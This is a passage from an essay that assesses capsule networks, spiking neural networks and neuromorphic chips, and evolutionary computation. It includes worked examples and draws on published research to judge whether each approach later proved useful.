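A different explanation is that the mechanism doesn't work as its designers believed. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, re-examined the 2017 comparisons and concluded that the convolutional network used in them was a weak baseline. They built another from the same two convolutional layers as the capsule network, followed by a step that averages each feature's response over the whole image. It got 94 per cent of the affNIST digits right, against the capsule network's 79 per cent, with fewer than half as many weights. This averaging is a more drastic form of the pooling that Hinton wanted to replace, yet the network using it classified the distorted digits more accurately.

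On overlapping digits, a convolutional network with larger feature detectors scored 97.1 per cent and the capsule network 95.2 per cent. A different convolutional network had won on affNIST, but it averages over the whole image, which blends two digits together. No single convolutional network beat capsules on every test, which is some evidence in favour of capsules.

Gu and colleagues then tested the components one at a time. Adding routing to a simplified capsule network lowered its accuracy on affNIST from 93.6 to 90.1 per cent. On overlapping digits, the capsule network scored 93.3 per cent with routing and 90.1 per cent without it. Routing therefore helped the network separate overlapping objects but made it worse at handling changes of viewpoint, even though the main argument for capsules had been that they would handle such changes well. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*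 (Paik et al., 2019) had already found that routing usually did not change the network's answer.

Mitterreiter and his co-authors looked for the parse tree by training 121 designs on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 and measuring how much the coupling weights varied from one image to the next. In the network they describe most fully, with 16 capsules in most layers, a typical capsule in the second or third layer in effect sent its output to fewer than two destinations across the whole test set. The routes were nearly fixed, so the network was not building a new tree for each image.

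Many capsules had also died, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for every image. In the fourth layer, 63 per cent were dead. The cause is the chain calculation in backpropagation, where the slope for a weight includes the value of the capsule below it as a factor, and the slope for that capsule includes the weight. Once both are close to zero, both slopes are too, and training cannot revive the capsule. Deeper networks did worse, with the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 79 per cent with two routing layers to 43 per cent with six.

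The paper's claim that networks with equal, fixed coupling weights outperform networks with routing is too broad. It holds for the affNIST results, where the best designs scored 92 per cent with equal weights and 88 per cent with routing. But on CIFAR-10, routing did at least as well in all 21 designs listed, and far better in some of the deeper ones.

### Bad luck with hardware or a flawed idea

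I think the flaws in routing explain more of capsule networks' failure than the hardware does. If capsules were a good idea on the wrong hardware, they should have done well on small problems and required too much computation on large ones. But plain convolutional networks did better in the digit experiments once the comparison was fair, and those experiments are small enough to run on almost anything. Making capsule networks deeper also lowered their accuracy, which would be unexpected if speed were the only obstacle.

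Defenders of capsules can reasonably reply that ordinary neural networks once had similar faults, such as fading error signals and poor results on larger pictures, and that researchers eventually overcame them with the help of faster machines. Slow hardware also limits how many experiments a team can run, so the team finds fewer of the small insights that the 2017 paper called for. On this view, Sara Hooker's hardware lottery could explain why nobody has repaired routing.

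The reply is weaker than it looks because many people did try. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed at least six other kinds of routing, along with deeper designs and new front ends. The best capsule result on ImageNet that Mitterreiter and his co-authors could find was 60 per cent accuracy, when the leading convolutional networks and transformers were at about 90 per cent. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, also points out that more varied training pictures and larger networks fixed many of the weaknesses in rival methods that capsules were meant to address.

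The broader idea that a network should represent objects as arrangements of parts has held up better than routing. Kosiorek and his co-authors gave networks sets of points from hidden squares and triangles and tested whether they could group the points by shape. The best network with part-whole geometry built in had an error rate of 2.8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the best network without it. But the networks were given the points as parts and did not have to find them in a picture.

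Levi and van der Wilk separately tested how well networks find parts and how well they assemble them into wholes, using artificial images of lines, characters and words whose parts were all known. When trained on few images, the 2017 capsule network was much less accurate than a modern convolutional network. When both received information about the parts, they did about equally well. The capsule network's main weakness was therefore in finding parts, which routing does not do. It also had no advantage at assembling them, the job Hinton's group had designed it for. On a separate test of assembly, a Set Transformer with at least two layers of self-attention had less than a tenth of the error of any other method tested.

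### The payoff so far

Work on capsules continues on a small scale. *MSPCaps* (2025) presents a new capsule design for recognising images and cites another from the same year for medical diagnosis. Researchers have tried capsules on many practical problems. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) cites uses in classifying brain tumours and breast tissue, and *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) cites lung cancer screening, traffic signs and product recommendations. The work on those last three uses dates from 2018 and 2019, soon after the original excitement, and publishing a test of capsules on a problem doesn't show that anyone prefers them for it.

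As of December 2026, capsules belong in the lowest grade of payoff, "none of these". The transformer's success doesn't move them up to "became a component". Self-attention also works on vectors and weights them by how well they match, but the transformer paper came out in the summer of 2017, a few months before the capsule paper, so that success is not a payoff from routing. Gu and his co-authors did show that the squashing function and the redrawing step can improve convolutional networks, but that falls well short of doing a necessary job in widely used systems.

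Hinton, the best-known advocate of routing by agreement, moved on from it within about two years, but he kept the goal of building networks that represent parts and wholes. In 2021 he proposed GLOM, a design for such a network that uses no routing. Nobody had yet built it when Mitterreiter and his co-authors wrote about it. The approach is still open if it is defined by that goal rather than by routing.

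The signs that preceded AlexNet (a product, gains from size and suitable hardware) would have been a better guide to capsules' prospects than Hinton's record, which would have led a forecaster in 2017 to expect a second revolution. Capsules had no product, did worst on the most realistic pictures, and by 2019 were known to run badly on the chips everyone else was using.

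## Spiking networks and brain-like chips

Capsule networks had to run on chips designed for other kinds of network, but researchers working on spiking neural networks, whose nodes exchange brief pulses as brain cells do, have spent decades building their own chips. The main attraction is low energy use. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the human brain's power use at 17 to 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor uses 700.

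### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary node adds up its weighted inputs, outputs a number immediately and keeps nothing for next time. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, which rises as pulses arrive and leaks away between them. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse, called a spike. All spikes are the same size, so their number and timing carry the information.

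The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give two versions, of which this is one:

*v*(*t* + 1) = λ × *v*(*t*) − *V* × *s*(*t*) + *x*(*t* + 1)

Here *v* is the potential, *x* is the weighted input arriving at that time step, *V* is the threshold, and λ is the share of the potential that survives from one step to the next. The term *s*(*t*) is 1 if the neuron fired at step *t* and 0 if it did not, so firing costs the neuron an amount *V*. With λ = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.5, the neuron fires at the third step:

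| Step | Carried over | Input | Potential | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.5 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8 × 1.22 − 1 = −0.024 | 0.5 | 0.476 | No |

Because of the leak, several inputs arriving close together can make this neuron fire when the same inputs spread over a longer period would not. A steady input of 0.15 would never make it fire, since the potential levels off at 0.75, where the amount lost at each step equals the amount added.

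### Training with a made-up slope

A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Widrow's jumping nodes would have posed the same problem for backpropagation.

The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network runs forwards with real spikes, but on the way back the calculation uses the slope of a smooth function instead. One simple choice is a triangle, with a slope of 1 at the threshold that falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. Suppose that a neuron with a threshold of 1 has reached a potential of 0.9, that a spike has just arrived over one of its connections, and that the error would fall if the neuron fired. If the slope of the error with respect to the neuron's output is −1, the slope for that connection's weight is:

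- with the true slope: −1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so training changes nothing
- with the surrogate: −1 × 0.9 × 1 = −0.9, so training raises the weight

Moving the weight by a fifth of its slope adds 0.18. The next time the same inputs arrive, the potential reaches 1.08 and the neuron fires.

The method works well for small networks. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021), a survey of results with Intel's research chip, describes two difficulties with larger ones. The surrogate is an approximation, and its errors accumulate as the network grows. And since each potential depends on the one before, backpropagation has to work back through every time step as well as every layer, which takes far more time and memory than training an ordinary network of the same size.

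Researchers can avoid both problems by training an ordinary network and converting it, so that a node's output becomes a neuron's firing rate. But counting spikes is a slow way to represent a number. Distinguishing 16 levels takes up to 15 time steps, and distinguishing 256 takes up to 255.

### The energy arithmetic

In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by its weight and adds the result to a total. A spike always has the value 1, so a spiking network can skip the multiplication and add the weight. When the sending neuron doesn't spike, the connection does nothing.

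Suppose an addition takes 1 unit of energy, and a multiplication and an addition together take 5. An ordinary connection uses 5 units for each input to the network, and a spiking connection uses 1 unit for each spike it carries while the network processes that input. The spiking network uses a fiftieth of the energy if the average connection carries one spike for every ten inputs, and the same amount as the ordinary network if it carries five spikes per input.

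Memory can reduce the saving much further. According to *Neuromorphic engineering*, loading a byte from a separate memory chip takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition. If both networks load a one-byte weight each time they use it, the ordinary connection needs 1,005 units per input and the spiking one 1,001 units per spike:

| Spikes per connection per input | Spiking network's energy use, arithmetic only | Spiking network's energy use, with weights loaded from separate memory |
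|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 times lower | 10 times lower |
| 1 | 5 times lower | About the same |
| 5 | The same | 5 times higher |

Most neuromorphic chips avoid this by storing weights beside the neurons. That is expensive, because Davies and colleagues estimate that memory on a processor chip costs about a hundred times as much per bit as ordinary memory chips. Graphics processors instead load a weight once and apply it to a whole batch of inputs. With a batch of 100, the ordinary connection in this example needs 15 units per input instead of 1,005.

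On Loihi, processing one spike at one connection takes more energy than a multiplication and an addition on a typical chip built for ordinary networks, because Loihi has extra hardware for irregular, sparsely connected networks. Updating the neurons' potentials also takes energy. A spiking chip therefore saves energy only if its neurons are silent most of the time, and it saves the most on tasks where little changes from one moment to the next.

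### Who paid for the chips

The modern field began with Carver Mead at Caltech in the 1980s, and three programmes account for its best-known large machines.

In 2014 IBM unveiled TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons that runs on 65 milliwatts. It came out of SyNAPSE, a programme at DARPA, the military agency that had largely dropped neural networks decades earlier. IBM put its funding from the programme at about $53 million. The chip was a feat of engineering, but Davies and colleagues found few, if any, published results in which it outperformed the best conventional chips of its time. They suspected it was too slow and too restrictive. On one image-processing problem, TrueNorth drew about as much power as Loihi but took at least a million times as long. They were judging a rival's product, so their verdict deserves some caution, but TrueNorth has since been retired without a commercial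 successor of the same design.

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme with a budget of about €600 million, spent part of that money on two machines, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Their main purpose was to speed up simulations of the brain, but Davies and his co-authors wrote that both had struggled to prove useful even for that. A second generation of SpiNNaker, called SpiNNaker2, is now on sale.

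Intel developed its Loihi chip with what its team called the modest resources of a research programme, and opened it to outside researchers in 2018. More than 100 groups had joined by 2021. In 2024, Intel delivered Hala Point, a machine built from the successor chip, to Sandia National Laboratories. The machine has 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

This is far more support than a few stubborn enthusiasts could have raised, and more dedicated hardware than capsule networks ever had, but it is still very little compared with what the dominant approach receives. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites a Yole Group estimate that the whole market for neuromorphic sensing and computing was worth $28 million in 2024, when Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $100 billion. Public grants can be small as well. The University of Texas at San Antonio has $4 million from the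 US National Science Foundation for THOR, a project to give researchers shared access to neuromorphic hardware (UTSA, 2025).

Kudithipudi and colleagues offer one reason for the shortage of money. Quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars partly because Shor's algorithm gives quantum computers a formal advantage at factoring large numbers. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable mathematical result for any important problem, and investors have found its supporters' appeal to the brain less persuasive.

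### Where Loihi won and lost

The Intel survey is the most useful evidence on what the chips can do, because it compares Loihi with conventional processors at similar accuracy and reports bad results along with good ones. Many of the comparisons use the energy-delay product, the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes, so a chip can't score well by saving energy but running very slowly.

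Ordinary networks converted to spiking ones had mixed results on Loihi. Almost all of them used less energy than on other hardware, in some cases a hundred times less. Small networks also ran about as fast, but large ones were much slower. Deeper networks needed more time steps to reach full accuracy, and networks too big for one chip had to send spikes between chips, over links with about a thirtieth of the capacity of the links within a chip.

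Networks trained directly with spikes did much better. One learned to recognise handwritten digits shown one pixel at a time. Its energy-delay product was 60,000 times lower than a graphics processor's when both handled one digit at a time, but only 37 times lower when the graphics processor worked on large batches. Most of the larger figure therefore came from making the graphics processor handle digits singly, which doesn't suit it. But one input at a time is the realistic test for a robot that must respond to each event as it happens.

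Loihi's other successes were mostly of this kind. To control a robot arm, a conventional processor used 4.6 times as much power as Loihi and a graphics processor 43 times as much. Loihi was also more accurate when the researchers simulated wear in the joints. A Loihi network modelled on the sense of smell learned ten chemicals from one sample each and identified 92 per cent of the test samples. A conventional deep network needed 3,000 samples of each chemical to match it and did better with 6,000, so Loihi's advantage was in learning from few samples rather than in final accuracy.

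According to Davies and colleagues, standard feedforward networks, which pass information straight from input to output, gained little or nothing from Loihi, and larger ones did significantly worse. AlexNet was a network of this type. Loihi also did less well on batched data throughput, maximum accuracy and silicon cost. The team concluded that Loihi's first commercial uses would probably be in sensors and robots, where problems are small and a quick response matters.

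Newer chips have not changed this much. Katti and his co-authors list peak efficiencies of about 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2 and 5.65 trillion for the H100 graphics processor. Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the H100, and SpiNNaker2 is only 13 per cent more efficient. Matching the H100's peak speed would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips, not counting the overhead of connecting them. These figures leave out the main strength of a spiking chip, which is the energy it saves when idle, but they show how little advantage remains when the chip is busy.

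### Spiking language models

In September 2025 a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain, two language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. If spikes worked well at that size, spiking networks could enter mainstream AI.

The group did not train the models from scratch. It started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and converted it using about 2 per cent of the data that training a new one would need. It also gave up the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which makes training large models unstable and leaves many neurons either silent or firing too much. The replacement has no leak, and its threshold adjusts to the typical size of the inputs:

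threshold = average size of the inputs ÷ *k*

number of spikes = input ÷ threshold, rounded to a whole number

The designers choose *k* to set how often neurons fire. With an average size of 0.6 and *k* = 2, the threshold is 0.3 and an input of 0.9 becomes three spikes. On a graphics processor, the model calculates with the number 3. Only a neuromorphic chip would spread the three spikes over time as separate pulses. During training, the "spiking" consists of rounding numbers to integers, which engineers also do to ordinary language models to reduce the computing resources they need to run.

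Spikes contribute little to the headline results. Pan and colleagues reported that the smaller model starts responding to a text of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) more than 100 times as fast as the original. This gain, measured on Nvidia graphics processors, comes from a form of self-attention that needs less computation. The figure for the original model at that length is an extrapolation. The main test scores are for a version without spikes, which scored 65.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2 for the original.

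The benefit of the spikes themselves is that they could save energy. In the smaller model, no spike occurs in 69 per cent of the available time slots, so a suitable chip could skip them. Graphics processors cannot take full advantage of this because they run on a fixed clock whether or not a spike has occurred.

The second version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026), converted a newer Qwen model, recovered most of its ability, and simulated a circuit designed for spikes. Adding the spikes reduced performance by 0.69 per cent, and the simulated circuit used 46 to 48 per cent less power than one that handled the same numbers as ordinary 8-bit integers. For the first version, the group had calculated a theoretical energy saving of about forty times, but compared with 16-bit arithmetic, which takes much more energy. An ordinary model could get a good part of that saving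 just by switching to smaller numbers. Halving the power would still be valuable in a phone or a robot if a real chip achieved it. But the new version also comes in a form without spikes for graphics processors, which is the form most users could run.

### Waiting for an AlexNet moment

In their 2025 review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi and colleagues predict an "AlexNet moment" for neuromorphic computing. They liken the field's present stage to the years when researchers refined convolutional networks by training them to read digits. They also point out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, so a neuromorphic breakthrough might come from a small machine and lead to much larger ones.

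The argument about small machines is good, but it also makes the absence of a breakthrough harder to explain. Small neuromorphic systems have been available to outside researchers for years. The largest systems have grown from about a million neurons on one TrueNorth chip to an announced 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2, yet nobody has shown a matching improvement in what they can do. AlexNet's size mattered because it brought a large gain in accuracy, whereas making a converted network larger on Loihi usually weakened the case for using the chip.

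The comparison is also weak on hardware. Neuromorphic chips have no equivalent of the gamers who paid for better graphics processors, so the field has to pay for its own hardware while competing with products that improve every year. Tobi Delbruck, a pioneer of neuromorphic sensors, acknowledges in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while conventional digital chips kept improving.

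Defenders reply that spiking networks haven't had a fair test, because their chips, software and training methods have never been mature at the same time. TrueNorth arrived before training with surrogate gradients was well established. Loihi had better training methods, but its programming tools were still fragmented in 2021. Katti and colleagues still name software, training and a lack of suitable applications as the main obstacles for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. In Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how a different kind of hardware can go unused because it lacks support, and then continue to lack support because it goes unused. Spiking networks would then still be at a disadvantage in what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, even though they have their own chips.

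This reply is stronger for spiking networks than it was for capsules. In small experiments, capsules did worse than plain convolutional networks once the comparison was fair, whereas Loihi beat its competition by wide margins in some cases. Davies and his co-authors could reasonably call their results a lower bound, given the size of their team and the immaturity of their tools. But better software would not make on-chip memory cheaper or stop a busy network from using more energy than a quiet one. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also set out the opposing view, that deep learning earned its success by producing better results as its hardware grew. The evidence from Loihi supports spending more on spiking networks for sensors and robots, but it gives much less reason to expect them to replace the networks behind today's language models.

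### A small niche

The field's clearest commercial product is the event-based camera, in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. At least five companies were bringing such cameras to market by 2021, and their design descends directly from an artificial retina built at Caltech in Mead's time. Neuromorphic engineering as a whole has found a niche because of these cameras. But the cameras are sensors, and an ordinary network can process their data. Spiking networks themselves have early products and promising demonstrations but are not clearly the standard choice for any job, so as of December 2026 their grade is still "none of these".

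That grade could soon improve. Katti and his co-authors expect the best opportunities in low-power devices such as robots and remote sensors, using networks trained on conventional hardware. They think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's in data centres in the near future. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Muir and Sheik, they list choices a company still has to make, including whether to use analogue or digital circuits, how closely to combine memory with computing, and whether the chip should learn or only run a finished network. If the field were close to taking over, more of these choices would probably be settled by now.

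Market forecasts are more optimistic, but their record is poor. The *Nature* review cites a prediction that neuromorphic chips would be a $557 million market by 2026, about twenty times Yole's estimate for 2024. Yole predicts $822 million by 2029. Delbruck expects something more modest and more plausible, that phones, wearable devices and robots will increasingly compute only when something changes. If they do so with ordinary digital chips and no spikes, the idea will have become part of other systems while spiking networks remain a specialist's tool.

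## Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A computer makes altered copies of its candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats the process many times. It lost to backpropagation as a way of training neural networks, but it is now a useful part of systems built on them. This makes it a good test of the assumption, sometimes made by critics of the comeback argument, that the dismissed approaches which never took over the field also never proved useful.

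### Genetic algorithms

The best-known method is the genetic algorithm. Suppose that a bag can hold 10 kg and that there are five items to choose from:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Value | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

A string of five digits can describe any way of packing the bag, with 1 for an item that goes in and 0 for an item that stays out. The score is the total value, or 0 if the bag is too heavy. Say the algorithm starts with four random strings: 11000 (A and B, scoring 7), 00010 (D, scoring 8), 01000 (B, scoring 4) and 11111 (everything, which is too heavy and scores 0). It then does three things:

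1. Selection keeps the two best strings, 11000 and 00010.
2. Crossover joins the first two digits of each parent to the last three of the other, which gives 11010 and 00000.
3. Mutation flips a few digits at random. Here it flips the third digit of the second child, which becomes 00100.

The first child packs A, B and D, weighs exactly 10 kg and scores 15, the highest possible score. Reaching it this quickly was lucky, and real problems can take hundreds of generations. The algorithm uses only the score, so it also works on problems where the score changes in jumps and backpropagation has no slope to follow.

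John Holland of the University of Michigan set out the theory in a 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He thought that much of the method's power came from crossover, which can combine good partial solutions from different parents. John Koza at Stanford later developed genetic programming, in which the individuals are small computer programs and crossover swaps pieces between them.

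Koza claimed that genetic programming could match human experts. A result counted as "human-competitive" if it passed one of eight tests, such as reproducing a patented invention. By 2010 Koza had listed 76 such results and argued that they had become more impressive as computers became faster. But the list includes only successes, so it is open to the same survivorship bias as the comeback argument.

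Evolutionary computation has always been a sizable field. It has had its own journal since 1993, and William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming alone lists more than 10,000 works. But researchers neglected the use of evolution to train large neural networks.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a separate branch of the field and the one most often used on neural networks. In the original version, from 1965, one parent had one offspring and the better of the two survived, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Modern versions combine the results from all the offspring, including the bad ones. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update:

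new weights = old weights + *α* × (sum of score × perturbation) ÷ (*n* × *σ*)

A perturbation is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. The algorithm makes *n* copies of the network, adds a different perturbation scaled by a small number *σ* to each, and scores the copies. The step size *α* sets how far the weights then move.

Take a network with two weights, both at 0, whose score is twice the first weight minus the second. With *σ* = 0.1 and four perturbations in opposite pairs, the calculation is:

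| Perturbation | Weights tried | Score | Score × perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) |

The last column adds up to (0.8, −0.4). Dividing by 4 × 0.1 gives (2, −1), the true slopes for the two weights. In practice the perturbations are random and the score is more complicated, so the result is only an estimate.

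Backpropagation usually finds the slopes with far less computation. Salimans and colleagues estimated that skipping it saves about two thirds of the computation, so running a network forwards and backwards takes about as much work as running it forwards three times. Backpropagation uses that work to find a slope for every weight, while an evolution strategy would get only three scores from it.

Dailey and colleagues calculated how the number of weights affects the estimate in the simplest case, where the score rises at a constant rate in one direction. A random perturbation moves the network about equally far in every direction, and only one of those directions is straight uphill. Averaging over *N* copies preserves the uphill movement and shrinks the sideways movement by the square root of *N*. For a network with *d* weights:

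sideways movement ÷ uphill movement = √((*d* − 1) ÷ *N*)

With a million weights and 10,000 copies, each update moves the network ten times as far sideways as uphill. Making the two distances equal would take about a million copies.

The number of weights can make the problem look harder than it is, because changing the weights in directions that barely affect the score does no harm. Salimans and colleagues gave the example of a simple model in which every input appears twice. It has twice as many weights, but finding good ones is no harder.

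### The 2017 revival

The OpenAI team, which included Ilya Sutskever of AlexNet, took advantage of how easily evolution strategies run on many processors at once. With backpropagation, the processors have to exchange a slope for every weight. With an evolution strategy, each processor can start with the seeds for the others' random numbers, so it can reconstruct their perturbations and needs to receive only their scores. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

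The team also tested the method on 51 Atari video games against A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Training took an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C, and the two methods used about the same amount of computation. But evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most games.

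Later that year, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) at Uber published *Deep Neuroevolution*, which begins with a version of the comeback argument. Old algorithms such as backpropagation had worked remarkably well with enough computing power, and the team wanted to know whether genetic algorithms would too. They used a very simple one, with a population of 1,000 and no crossover, to train networks with more than four million weights on 13 Atari games.

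The genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN (another reinforcement learning method) each had the best score on three games, and A3C had the best score on four. Training the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. However, purely random search also beat A3C on six of the games and DQN on three. Such and colleagues saw this as a sign that following the slope can lead a network to a worse solution. It also suggests that some of the games were weak tests of any learning method.

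Evolutionary computation did not repeat the success of backpropagation. Researchers used it for tasks such as drug discovery and tuning the settings of other algorithms, according to Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. But reinforcement learning with backpropagation became the standard way to improve language models after their initial training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, blame the neglect of evolution strategies on a belief that they could not handle large models. Earlier work had stopped at models with a few million weights, and language models have billions.

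### Language models that propose the mutations

Genetic programming had a different problem. People had to write the rules for changing programs by hand, and it was hard to write rules that produced sensible changes. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose better ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this idea in 2023 to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines, with millions of proposals from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its main loop in *AlphaEvolve*:

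1. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score new versions automatically.
2. The system picks a parent and some other programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model suggests changes to the parent.
4. The system runs and scores the new program, adds it to the database if it is promising, and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they cannot be applied recursively to multiply larger matrices. In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

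Google compared other results with the methods its engineers already used. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another rule made an important calculation in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster than the experts' version, which shortened training by 1 per cent. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

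It is less clear how much of this success is due to evolution. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the language model the same starting program, and it did significantly worse. This shows that building on earlier attempts helps, but not that selecting the fittest ones does.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, separated the two. Their simplest method sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best. A second method generated programs in rounds, showing the model randomly chosen programs from the previous round that had run successfully, regardless of score. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and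 the second on six.

The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably at a much lower cost. It did far worse at packing spheres in 11 dimensions, reaching 438 spheres to AlphaEvolve's 593, so a longer and more elaborate search may still be worthwhile on some problems.

How people set up a problem can matter more than the search. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

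Other groups have built many similar systems, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30 per cent of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some of the improvements are new algorithms, but much of the search is routine tuning or repetition.

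### Tuning language models

The other method to return is evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues used them to adjust every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights, making only 30 perturbed copies at a time. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. The best result for reinforcement learning was 21.4 points, from GRPO, a method that has the model write several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

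A second team got less impressive results when it compared the same evolution strategy with GRPO on two small models and four sets of problems. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. The original study had also tested both models. In that study, the larger model scored at most 14.8 per cent on Countdown with GRPO and 37.3 per cent with evolution strategies. In the new study, it scored 56.4 per cent with GRPO and 53.0 per cent with evolution strategies. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies may therefore have come from how the first team ran GRPO.

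Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies made the model forget. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent, while with GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO, as one would expect from a method that moves them mostly in directions that do little to improve performance on the training task.

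By the formula above, a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. Tuning seems to work anyway because few of those directions affect the score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the score curves in relatively few directions once a model has had its initial training, which uses backpropagation.

Dailey and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, found that for much of the training all 30 copies scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. Because there are so many weights, the perturbations are all almost the same length, and each copy loses about the same amount just from being moved. The remaining differences between the scores show which directions are better, and the algorithm takes a much smaller step in those directions. A method that kept only offspring fitter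 than their parent would have made no progress.

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same weights to many inputs, but in an evolution strategy every copy of the model has different weights. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this with EGGROLL, a method that builds each copy's perturbation from two short lists of random numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers per copy, down from about 16.8 million. The processor can do the main calculation once for all copies and add a small correction for each. This made training large models with many copies about a hundred times faster.

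On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. This type of model leaves more memory free for running many copies. The two methods did about equally well on Qwen models, which have the more usual transformer design. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) have since improved EGGROLL in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, with significant gains in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights.

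Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch without backpropagation. With more than a million copies, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar dimensions trained by a basic form of backpropagation, but training it took about 180 times as much graphics processor time.

### A late success or a useful part

Supporters of evolutionary computation can reasonably call this a delayed success. AlphaEvolve has the same basic design as Koza's genetic programming, with a population of programs, a source of variation and an automatic score. Genetic programming had lacked a good way to change programs, and important results followed within a few years of one becoming available, much as they did when neural networks got suitable graphics processors. Qiu's team also overturned a specific reason for dismissing evolution strategies, the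 belief that they needed populations in the thousands, which *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls a "long-held assumption".

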